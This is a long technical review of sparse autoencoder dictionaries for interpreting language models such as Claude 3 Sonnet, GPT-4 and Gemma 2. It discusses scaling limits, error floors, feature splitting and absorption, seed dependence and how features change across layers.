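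The rule is based on three dictionaries for one model, and on concepts that are mostly names of physical things. It may not hold for abstract concepts such as sarcasm, whose frequency is much harder to count. It is also unclear whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' training text or in Sonnet's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the dictionaries' text, researchers could obtain latents for a rare subject by training on more text about it, but this might not work if it depends on Sonnet's.

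### A concept seen once in a billion tokens

By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Anthropic has not published the size of Sonnet's residual stream, so this example assumes 4,096 dimensions. Each latent then has 4,096 parameters in the encoder and 4,096 in the decoder. A billion latents would need about 8 trillion parameters for one layer, even if none died. If 65% died, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, a dictionary with a billion live latents would need about 23 trillion.

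Such a dictionary would also need a great deal of text. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) points out that a feature that occurs with probability p on each token is absent from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens therefore has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a billion tokens. If it is absent, training repeatedly on the same stored activations can't recover it. The activations also take up a lot of storage, about 8 terabytes for a billion vectors of 4,096 numbers at two bytes per number.

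An autoencoder probably needs more than one example of a feature to learn it. If it needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, then, as Templeton and colleagues note, the data needed to learn N features grows in proportion to N. Width also grows in proportion to N, so compute would grow as N². Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

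A dictionary that has no latent for a concept may still represent it with a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could specify with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. It could represent the boroughs that lack their own latents in the same way. The missing latents matter more to someone searching for a particular concept, who would have to know which combination to look for, than to someone who only wants an accurate reconstruction.

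### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

A few weeks after Anthropic's paper, Gao and colleagues described a TopK dictionary with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's residual stream activations over 40 billion tokens. They chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network because they expected a layer near the end to contain many features, but wanted to avoid the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token. Only 7% of the latents were dead. That left about 15 million live ones, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, even though that one was twice as wide.

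When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large drop in compute. The dictionary scored 98.2% on the older "loss recovered" scale, but almost any dictionary for the residual stream does well on that scale. Neither figure measures the share of features the dictionary found.

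The number of live latents also overstates how many recognisable concepts the dictionary found. According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, many latents fired with no clear pattern or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode. The training data may be partly responsible. Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour.

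### Error that extra width does not remove

Gao and colleagues also trained GPT-4 dictionaries of many sizes until they stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the results. For n latents, of which K are active on each token, it has the form

FVU = A n^(−s) + B.

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and the second does not. A, s and B all depend on K. With the published constants, the formula for K = 32 is approximately 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20, and for K = 128 it is 2.14 n^(−0.221) + 0.18. These give the following values:

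| Latents | FVU, K = 32 | FVU, K = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At K = 32, making the dictionary a thousand times wider lowers the FVU by only about 0.11, and most of the remaining unexplained variance would persist at any width. Raising K, the number of active latents, also lowers the FVU, but K can't rise far before the dictionary stops being sparse. The formula also fails when K approaches the number of dimensions in the stream, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

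The researchers had not been sure that there would be a floor, but including one made the formula fit much better. One possible explanation is that part of each activation vector is unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary describes very inefficiently. If so, even a dictionary with a latent for every feature would leave some variance unexplained, and not all the missing variance would be due to missing concepts. The formula comes from a single layer, so the size of the floor may differ elsewhere in the network. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines how it varies from layer to layer.

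Training data may not have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, n. In the GPT-4 results, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew only as n^0.65. If that continued, the 83-fold increase in latents would take about 1,500 times as much compute instead of 7,000. But Gao and colleagues say the trend must break at some point, because the amount of data per latent would otherwise approach zero.

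Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active latents, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet are now old models. If their successors follow the same trend, a dictionary of 16 million latents would have a higher error on them.

### When a common feature takes up many latents

So far the argument has assumed that each new latent goes to a new feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask when that is true. They treat training as a problem of sharing out N latents. Feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ latents. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it occurs, the total loss is

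Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ),

and the best dictionary makes this as small as possible with N latents.

Suppose first that every feature is either on or off. When a feature is on, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and λ, the penalty for one active latent, if it has one. Extra latents for the same feature don't reduce the loss further. If feature i is on with probability pᵢ, giving it a latent lowers the expected loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), so a dictionary with N latents does best by covering the N most common features. This would explain why common concepts had latents in Anthropic's dictionaries and rare ones did not. It can also explain the power laws, because if the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from the features without latents falls as N^−α.

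Some features may instead be feature manifolds, which vary continuously in several dimensions. A model might represent times of the week on a circle. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests that finding midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence for such a feature. A dictionary can cover a circle with four latents, or with dozens that each cover a shorter arc. When Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points around a circle, each extra latent lowered the loss slightly until there were dozens.

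Dividing up a common manifold can then reduce the loss more than learning a rare feature does. Suppose that a manifold occurs on 10% of tokens and that its loss with n latents is n^−0.1. Its millionth latent lowers the total loss by about

0.1 × 0.1 × (10⁶)^−1.1 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

The first latent for a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens lowers the loss by at most 10⁻⁹. Training would therefore favour adding another latent to the manifold over representing the rare feature, even after a million latents had been assigned to the manifold.

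This becomes a serious problem when the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β and β is smaller than α. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was such a manifold, every other feature was either on or off, and α was 0.5. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents recovered only 3 million features.

The researchers leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. Autoencoders trained on points on the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions had a β of only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic, since features vary in strength. They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents dividing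 up a manifold should point in nearly the same direction, but few latents in these dictionaries did.

Their estimate of α is less convincing. They plotted how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries, from the most to the least active, and found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a logarithmic scale. They took α to be roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative. Zipf's law corresponds to an α of about zero, and β would then also have to be close to zero for a manifold to absorb most of the latents. The simulated outcome is therefore possible, but there is little evidence yet that it happens in language models.

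### How many features are missing

Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found close to all the features in Sonnet, even in the middle layer alone. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short." They had no estimate of the total and were unsure whether finding all the features was the right way to frame the goal.

Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, roughly estimates the size of the gap in Anthropic's July bulletin. The largest dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets intersect. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features. A hundred times the 12 million live latents would be more than a billion. OpenAI similarly wrote that a full map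 of a frontier model might need billions or even trillions of latents.

Olah's argument assumes that the model has a separate feature for each coffee shop. The model might instead combine features for coffee shops, streets and neighbourhoods, just as two latents can specify New York City, and then far fewer features would be missing. We therefore can't infer how many directions a model uses to store facts from the number of facts it can recall.

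If most features are that rare, Olah thinks some may be effectively impossible to find without much more efficient methods. Templeton and colleagues estimated that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more compute than training the model. They suggested splitting a dictionary into parts and running only some of them on each token, so that very wide dictionaries would need less compute. They also hoped to learn rare features from less data by using gradients, which measure how strongly each part of an activation vector affects the model's predictions. Anthropic briefly tried the gradient method on a one-layer model and found latents that seemed about as good as ordinary ones, but did not consider the result conclusive.

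## Do larger dictionaries find new concepts or divide old ones?

Larger dictionaries do both, so the number of live latents is a poor guide to the number of concepts in a dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The eleven point in similar directions, and each has a narrower meaning than the original. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes, while the smallest has no similar latents nearby.

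The widest dictionary has about eleven times as many live latents as the narrowest. The San Francisco latent split into eleven, but it is a hand-picked example and probably not typical. If every latent had split that way, the widest dictionary would contain almost nothing new.

### Sorting new latents from redundant ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used a technique they call stitching to measure how much information a wide dictionary captures that a narrow one lacks. They add a latent from the wide dictionary to the narrow one. The reconstruction error falls if the latent carries information that the narrow dictionary lacks. The error rises if the narrow dictionary already represents that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

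The researchers trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Testing every combination of latents would have taken too much compute, so they compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. A latent usually lowered the error if its similarity to every latent in the narrow dictionary was below 0.7, and usually raised it otherwise.

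By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary were new compared with the dictionary of 768. The other 879 represented much the same information as the smaller dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), however, put the share of new latents at only a third when they summarise the stitching results in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The share also depends on the cutoff, which Leask and colleagues had to lower to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

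One of the new latents fires on "make sure", and its closest match in the narrow dictionary has a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent fires, the narrow dictionary's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the wider dictionary's is only 0.29 higher. The narrow dictionary seems to be missing something, and the pattern was similar across all 657 new latents.

Adding the new latents lowered the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%. The complete wider dictionary's error is 18% lower than the narrow one's, so the redundant latents must account for much of the improvement. When the researchers replaced narrow latents with the redundant latents that resembled them, fewer latents were active on an average token. The benefit of dividing an old concept is therefore a shorter description of information the narrow dictionary already had.

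### Why sparsity favours narrow latents

Some redundant latents resembled several narrow ones at once, which ordinary splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Both reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the model has only six features.

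A related problem arises when one concept always comes with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the example of the word "short", which always starts with S. Let **s** be a direction of length 1 for "starts with S", and let **t** be a perpendicular direction of length 1 for everything else about "short". The activation vector for "short" is then **s** + **t**. For simplicity, suppose that the vector for any other S-word is just **s**. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct all these words perfectly:

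| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row of the S latent | **s** | **s** − **t** |
| Direction of the S latent | **s** | **s** |
| Encoder row of the "short" latent | **t** | **t** |
| Direction of the "short" latent | **t** | **s** + **t** |
| S latent's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" latent's activation on "short" | 1 | 1 |
| S latent's activation on other S-words | 1 | 1 |

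With absorption, the S latent is off for "short" because (**s** − **t**) · (**s** + **t**) = 1 − 1 = 0. The "short" latent supplies both directions alone. Suppose a text contains 1,000 S-words, including 10 instances of "short". The activations add up to 1,010 with separate latents and 1,000 with absorption. The reconstructions are equally good, so training favours absorption because its total activation is smaller.

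Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the S direction can be partly absorbed and the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof allows the direction **s** + **t** to have a length of about 1.41, whereas real L1 dictionaries either fix the length at 1 or penalize it. Correcting for this raises the penalty for "short" from 1 to 1.41, which is still less than the penalty of 2 with separate latents.

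Absorption also appears in autoencoders trained on artificial data. Chanin and colleagues generated vectors from four features and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. If the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent often still fired when both were present, but much more weakly.

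### A latent that misses the word "short"

The same thing happens in a real dictionary. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent seems to fire on words starting with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can correctly give the word's first letter. A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the S latent's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

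To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent impaired the model's answer far more than switching off any other. After they removed the S component from that latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Its count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent still fires weakly. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about a token's first letter to other tokens.

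First letters are convenient for studying absorption because the correct answer is always known. But thousands of words share a first letter, and absorption may be less common for concepts with fewer special cases. If it affects a latent for deception, the latent could fail to fire on a whole type of deception, and someone who read only the text on which it fires would not notice.

### Taking latents apart

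If wide dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break their latents down. Leask and colleagues tried this by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's latents. For 49,152 latents from GPT-2 small, this produced a meta-dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which are active for each original latent.

The latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last one if the Einstein latent had absorbed "starts with E". The meta-latents for the Android operating system latent include ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

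The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts, called meta-latents, and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072, which suggests that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of those in narrow ones.

However, the meta-dictionary explains only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Being able to break down a latent also does not prove that the model treats its parts separately.

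### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general latents intact by changing the training loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct each activation vector on their own, and so do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and all 65,536. The loss adds up the squared errors of the five reconstructions.

This penalizes absorption. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. The smallest dictionary then has to reconstruct **s** + **t** without the "short" latent. If the S latent fires, only **t** is missing and the squared error is 1. If absorption has switched the S latent off, both directions are missing and the error is 2. The penalty applies only between groups, so two latents in the same group can still absorb from each other.

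Bussmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary BatchTopK on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active latents per token, they measured the following:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

When more latents were active, the two methods worsened the model's predictions by similar amounts, and their latents were about equally easy to explain. The main drawback was that training took about 50% longer. That looks worthwhile for most dictionary users, although the method's inventors ran the comparison and measured absorption only on spelling.

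The results also weaken the case that splitting and absorption are unavoidable in wide dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues attribute both problems to the usual training loss, and a fairly simple change to that loss removed most of the absorption they could measure. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee that the same latents will appear in another run.

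### Changing the random seed

A number called the seed determines the random values from which an autoencoder starts training. If a dictionary lists the features that a model really has, the seed should hardly affect it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the latents in each pair of dictionaries one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

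In a dictionary of 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M, 42% of the latents were shared, compared with only 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 for an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia MLP, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

The unmatched latents were harder to explain on average, but many had clear explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

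The model could still have a definite set of features. If it has far more features than the dictionary has latents, each run may learn a different selection of them. But dictionaries seem to learn common concepts first, so two runs should still share most of the common ones. In the Pythia dictionaries, the latents that fired most often tended to recur in every run, though many unmatched latents also fired frequently. Nine runs are too few to tell whether more runs would eventually produce a match for every latent.

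Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents having a close match in another dictionary of the same width. Their autoencoders used ReLU with an L1 penalty and were mostly narrower, and Paulo and Belrose found that both differences increase overlap. TopK reconstructs better than ReLU, but its latents overlapped less even at the same sparsity. Longer training increased the overlap, while having more active latents reduced it.

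The seed also matters when researchers compare layers. Google's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every Gemma Scope dictionary used the same seed. Latents at neighbouring layers may therefore match partly because they started from the same values.

The question was still open in 2026. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

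### What no latent explains

Gao and colleagues found an error floor that extra width does not remove. This finding prompted *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), which examines what the error consists of.

They fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the original activation vector x. A feature with no latent would leave its whole contribution in the error, and a linear map can pick out a contribution that lies along a fixed direction, so the predictable part of the error is a plausible place to look for missing features. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. Shrinkage can't fully explain this, because the predicted error did not simply point in the same direction as x.

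The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed sparsity in the middle layers they studied in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Only the linear part shrank. If that continues, wider dictionaries will keep finding missing features but will never remove the nonlinear error. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly with width, though the researchers had fewer dictionaries to test there.

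Wide dictionaries also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as narrow ones. The size of a narrow dictionary's error on a token was a good predictor of the size of a wide dictionary's error.

To see whether the nonlinear error contains ordinary features, the researchers trained new autoencoders separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one dictionary's error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to explain. The differences are small but fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. Both parts still worsened the language model's predictions, roughly in proportion to their size.

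A slower, more thorough search for the best latents reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network did somewhat better, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. Some of that error may come from the autoencoder itself rather than from how the model represents features.

### Days of the week on a circle

A dictionary can also mislead when a feature has more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Engels and other collaborators that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. According to Leask and colleagues, the same work found a group of latents in GPT-2 whose combined output traces a cycle on weekday names.

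Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. A dictionary could describe them with seven latents, one for each day, and counting latents would then give seven features. Each latent would be easy to explain, but the list would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, or that all seven days belong to one two-dimensional feature.

Stitching could also misclassify latents here. Neighbouring days would be about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. If a narrow dictionary had latents for Monday and Wednesday and a wider one added Tuesday, the 0.7 rule would classify the Tuesday latent as new, even though the narrow dictionary's directions already span the whole circle. Paulo and Belrose suggest that such features may also contribute to the differences between seeds, because many different sets of straight directions can cover a curved shape.

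It isn't clear how common these features are. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict an activation vector's squared length almost perfectly from the vector itself. They take this as a sign that a sum of many one-dimensional features may describe activations well, though the test is indirect.

### Useful without being unique

The dictionaries can still be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend the method even though they reject the idea that an autoencoder finds a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They advise trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition". If a latent reliably picks out legal citations, a researcher can use it to find them even if another training run would have divided legal text differently.

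This reply works for tasks in which a researcher can check a latent against examples, but not for claims about everything in a model. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. The list would have to be complete, and each latent would have to fire whenever its concept was present. A dictionary could lack a latent for lying just because it is too narrow or came from an unlucky seed.

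## What does a study of one layer leave out?

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature at one layer would miss features that exist only at other layers, and it wouldn't show how the model computed the features it lists. Researchers still have good reasons to start with a single layer, usually in the residual stream near the middle of the network.

### The case for the middle layer

Because the residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, a dictionary trained on it can capture features from any earlier layer, while a dictionary for one MLP covers only what that MLP computes. A dictionary for the MLP's neurons also typically needs about four times as many parameters as a residual stream dictionary with the same number of latents.

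Choosing which layer to study is more a matter of judgement. The first layers mostly process the token itself and its position, and the last ones mostly predict the next token. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle because they expected abstract features there, and latents such as the one for errors in code fit that expectation. Gao and colleagues chose a later layer of GPT-4.

Researchers still study single layers. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) mainly uses layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, following earlier work, and repeats some of its analyses at layer 14.

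### A question about Kobe Bryant

Templeton and colleagues tested how much the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet could reveal about an answer that takes several steps. They gave the model the unfinished statement "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the model has to get from Bryant to California and then to Sacramento.

The researchers ablated, or switched off, one active latent at a time from the dictionary of 1 million latents. They measured how much this reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany", the capital Sonnet was next most likely to name. The five latents with the largest effects fire on Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which are much the same things a person would mention when explaining the answer.

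Someone who looked only at the most active latents would have missed the Lakers, California and Los Angeles latents, which ranked 70th, 97th and 162nd by activation on this prompt. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest ablation effects.

Many strongly active latents respond to the wording of a prompt. Another prompt was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which Sonnet should complete with "sad". Of the three most active latents, excluding those for the start of the text, one fires on the "be" in phrases like "want to be" and another on the word "alone". But of the two that mattered most for the answer, one fires on a wish to be alone and the other on sadness.

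Ablation is slow because it takes a separate run of the model for each latent. A quicker estimate, called attribution, multiplies a latent's activation by how steeply the preference for "Sacramento" rises along that latent's direction. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also in the top ten by ablation.

The researchers also asked about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, which is Boston. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries and competitors, while the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The latents for the state and city therefore seem to matter only when the answer depends on those places.

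Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". When they compared "Sacramento" with other alternatives, they sometimes found latents broadly related to trivia questions or places. On some other prompts, the important latents represented only the wording of the input or the upcoming output, with no recognisable intermediate steps. They suspect that in those cases the model did most of the computation before or after the middle layer. They mention preliminary results in which autoencoders at other layers did reveal intermediate steps of various computations.

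Another possible explanation is that an intermediate step was present at the middle layer but had no latent of its own. This could happen because the dictionary lacked latents for many concepts that Sonnet can write about, including a good part of the London boroughs. Finding out which explanation is right for a given prompt would require dictionaries for other layers.

### Features that exist only at other layers

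Because the residual stream is a sum, a feature stays in it until a later layer writes something that cancels it. If an early layer writes 2d, where d is the feature's direction, and a later MLP writes −2d, the feature is gone. This is useful once the model has used the feature, because it reduces interference with other features.

A feature can also fade without being cancelled. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) found that the average length of the residual stream vector increases across the layers of the models studied. A contribution of fixed size then makes up a smaller share of the vector at each layer, and an autoencoder trained on squared error gains less by representing it.

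Attention can also move information to other tokens, as it does with first letters in Gemma 2 2B. A researcher who looked for a token's first letter at that token's position in a late layer might conclude that the model never represented it.

Other features form in later layers, so a middle-layer dictionary misses them. None of the five most important latents for the Bryant prompt represented Sacramento. Perhaps Sonnet had not computed the answer by the middle layer, although the dictionary may have had no latent for the city.

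### Features spread over several layers

Templeton and colleagues believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that the model computes or represents each of them partly in one layer and partly in others. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce one loss. That loss may be the same whether a feature comes from the 17th MLP, the 18th, or partly from each, so training does little to keep a feature in one layer. The researchers suspect that this already happens in fairly small models and gets worse with size, but they don't measure how common it is.

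Suppose a model uses one direction, d, to recognise the Golden Gate Bridge. The MLP in layer 10 writes d when the text mentions a bridge, and the MLP in layer 11 writes d when the text mentions a landmark in San Francisco. The numbers below are the amounts of d.

| Text mentions | Layer 10 writes | Layer 11 writes | Stream after layer 10 | Stream after layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
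| Brooklyn Bridge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alcatraz | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the MLP in layer 10 writes the same output for the Golden Gate Bridge and the Brooklyn Bridge, and the MLP in layer 11 writes the same output for the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz. Neither output alone identifies the Golden Gate Bridge, but a neuron in layer 12 that activates only when both are present will respond only to that bridge. A dictionary for layer 10's output could have a latent for bridges, and one for layer 11's output could have a latent for San Francisco landmarks, but neither would reveal that the two layers together represent the Golden Gate Bridge.

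A dictionary that reads the stream after layer 10 captures only half of the feature. Its latent fires equally on the Golden Gate Bridge and the other bridge, so a researcher would label it "bridges". A dictionary that reads the stream after layer 11 can tell them apart, because a latent with a threshold of 1.5 would fire only on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Templeton and colleagues consider the residual stream only a partial remedy for features spread across layers, because any part of a feature that comes from a later layer is still missing. Reading the last layer would include every part, but by then the model may have cancelled features that it used earlier. Crosscoders, whose latents reconstruct several layers at once, are a more direct attempt to solve the problem.

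### Separating attention from the MLP

The stream also doesn't show which sublayer added what. Suppose the amount of a "California" feature on a token rises from 0 to 2 within one layer. Attention may have copied it from an earlier token, or the MLP may have produced it from features already on this token. Or attention may have added 3 and the MLP removed 1. All three leave the same vector in the stream, so the vector alone can't show how the model produced the feature.

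In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tried to infer where features came from by comparing dictionaries. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they found the latent with the most similar direction in the stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. Then they checked which matches were active on the same token. If only the match in the earlier stream was active, the layer had probably passed the feature along. If only the MLP match was active, the MLP had probably created the feature. If the earlier-stream and MLP matches were both active, the MLP had probably modified an existing feature.

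Researchers traced where active latents in Gemma 2 2B came from, using 5,000 tokens of web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code. In layers 0 to 5, the origin of many latents was unclear. The pattern of origins was steadier in layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, a growing share of active latents came from the previous layer's residual stream, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. Later layers of this model therefore seem to form fewer new features.

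Attention matches were seldom active. This could be because the attention dictionaries were weak. The researchers had to train these themselves because the Gemma Scope ones take a vector with a different number of dimensions. But they saw a somewhat similar pattern in a Llama model, so the pattern may be real.

### The steps between features

All five important latents for the Bryant prompt are at the same layer. Ablation shows that each affects the answer, but not whether the Lakers latent helped produce the California latent. Earlier layers could have retrieved both directly from the name "Kobe Bryant". To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need latents from at least two layers and a way to connect them, which attribution graphs provide for a single prompt.

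Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for connections that hold over many prompts. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, using a dictionary of 24,576 latents for each of its 12 layers. For each of the about 6 billion pairs of latents in neighbouring layers, they calculated how closely the two latents' activity was related.

Some latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 fired almost only when two layer-1 latents were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Others became more specialised. A latent at layer 2 fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related one at layer 4 fired only on evidence in court. A dictionary for layer 4 alone would include the specialised latent but not show that it developed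 from a general one.

These are correlations, and two latents can fire together without either affecting the other. When Balcells and colleagues switched off some of the earlier latents, those with stronger correlations tended to have larger effects on the later ones, but the relationship was weak. Laptev and colleagues ran a similar test at layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent's closest match and checking whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest. When several matches were active, removing only one had a smaller effect, as we would expect if a feature draws on several sources.

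### How much changes from one layer to the next

One layer of a 26-layer model would hold about 4% of the model's features if no two layers shared any, and all of them if every layer had the same ones. The evidence suggests that the actual share is somewhere in between, but the estimate depends heavily on how strictly researchers define a match between features in different layers.

Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passing through to the next layer only if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the activity of a latent in that layer. They chose this strict threshold by showing an experimenter pairs of explanations and asking whether the two explanations in each pair seemed equivalent. One latent for the word "panic" met the threshold at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of all latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to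 80% in the later layers.

This definition overstates how much the model's concepts change between layers. A latent for long number sequences at layer 8 has a correlation of 0.82 with one for phone numbers at layer 9, yet the first counts as disappearing and the second as new. Training adds further mismatches. Paulo and Belrose found that even two dictionaries for the same layer don't match completely.

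A feature could also seem to disappear because the next layer's dictionary lacks a latent for it. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took latents with no close counterpart at the next layer and looked for their directions in the part of the stream that the next dictionary failed to reconstruct. They found no evidence of those directions there. The features may have split or merged with others.

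Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, found more continuity in Gemma 2 2B. They paired each latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another, choosing the pairs that made the weights as similar as possible overall. They first rescaled the weights using each latent's JumpReLU threshold, because activation vectors get longer in later layers. They then used GPT-4o mini to compare the written explanations of the paired latents. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the explanations gradually became less alike but remained noticeably similar for about five layers.

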